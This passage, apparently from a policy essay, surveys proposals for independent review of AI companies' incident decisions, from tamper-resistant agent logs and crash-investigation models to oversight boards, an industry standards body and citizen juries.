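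The office also needs a way to check whether a company has left anything out of its files. Hoefer reports that American agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026 that calls on developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. With such records, an inspector could compare a few files each month with the original logs. She would not catch every omission, but a company would risk exposure each time it left out an awkward message.

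Crash investigators have stronger powers. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, can visit the site, read the flight logs and interview staff. It can't make rules, so a separate agency has to act on what it finds. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a government agency for AI that could both obtain the information and order a developer to improve its security. *Beyond Training* (2026) defends keeping these roles separate, warning that when one body plays several roles, operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them. In reviewing a decision not to act, it matters most that whoever assembles the file is separate from the company. The panel can safely have the power to order a remedy, because it has no earlier decision of its own to protect.

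### Who has proposed AI review panels

The most detailed proposals for binding review come from members of Meta's Oversight Board. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) urge AI companies to set up independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. The companies would have to fund these bodies irrevocably and could not remove members without cause. To support their case, Yoshino and Lemos cite the board's more than 200 binding decisions and over 300 recommendations to Meta. By the board's own count, Meta adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part.

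A founding member of the board makes a similar case in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, but warns that a body which only responds to individual cases after harm is too slow for AI. The warning is fair, and the dissent trigger partly answers it by starting a review before anyone is hurt. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, reports that the board is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta, so these writers also have a stake in the idea. That is a reason to check their figures, but their experience is still useful.

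Other proposals rely on professionals. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, The Tyee published a call for an independent triage body and for Parliament to set legal thresholds for police referrals. GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and follow-up to make sure developers fix the faults. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants the United States to require independent reviewers inside AI companies immediately. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the British Parliament's human rights committee has called for a new oversight body with enforcement powers.

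OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that the stockbrokers' body works only because a public regulator oversees it, and that the AI body has no such regulator. Without one, it would have trouble forcing its own funders to disclose information they wanted to hide.

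Most proposals to use citizens chosen by lot concern general policy. Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help set the pace of AI development. Antoine Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* comes closer to the Japanese model. It describes several juries working in parallel, one of them on safety review, with a public record of every hearing. A public record would suit policy hearings, but not the review of a file full of a user's private messages.

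A company could try the design before any law required it. Diab reports that OpenAI assured Canada's AI minister it would re-examine past cases under its new rules. OpenAI could give the files from some of those cases, with names removed, to two panels of citizens and a group of threat specialists, and compare their answers with its own.
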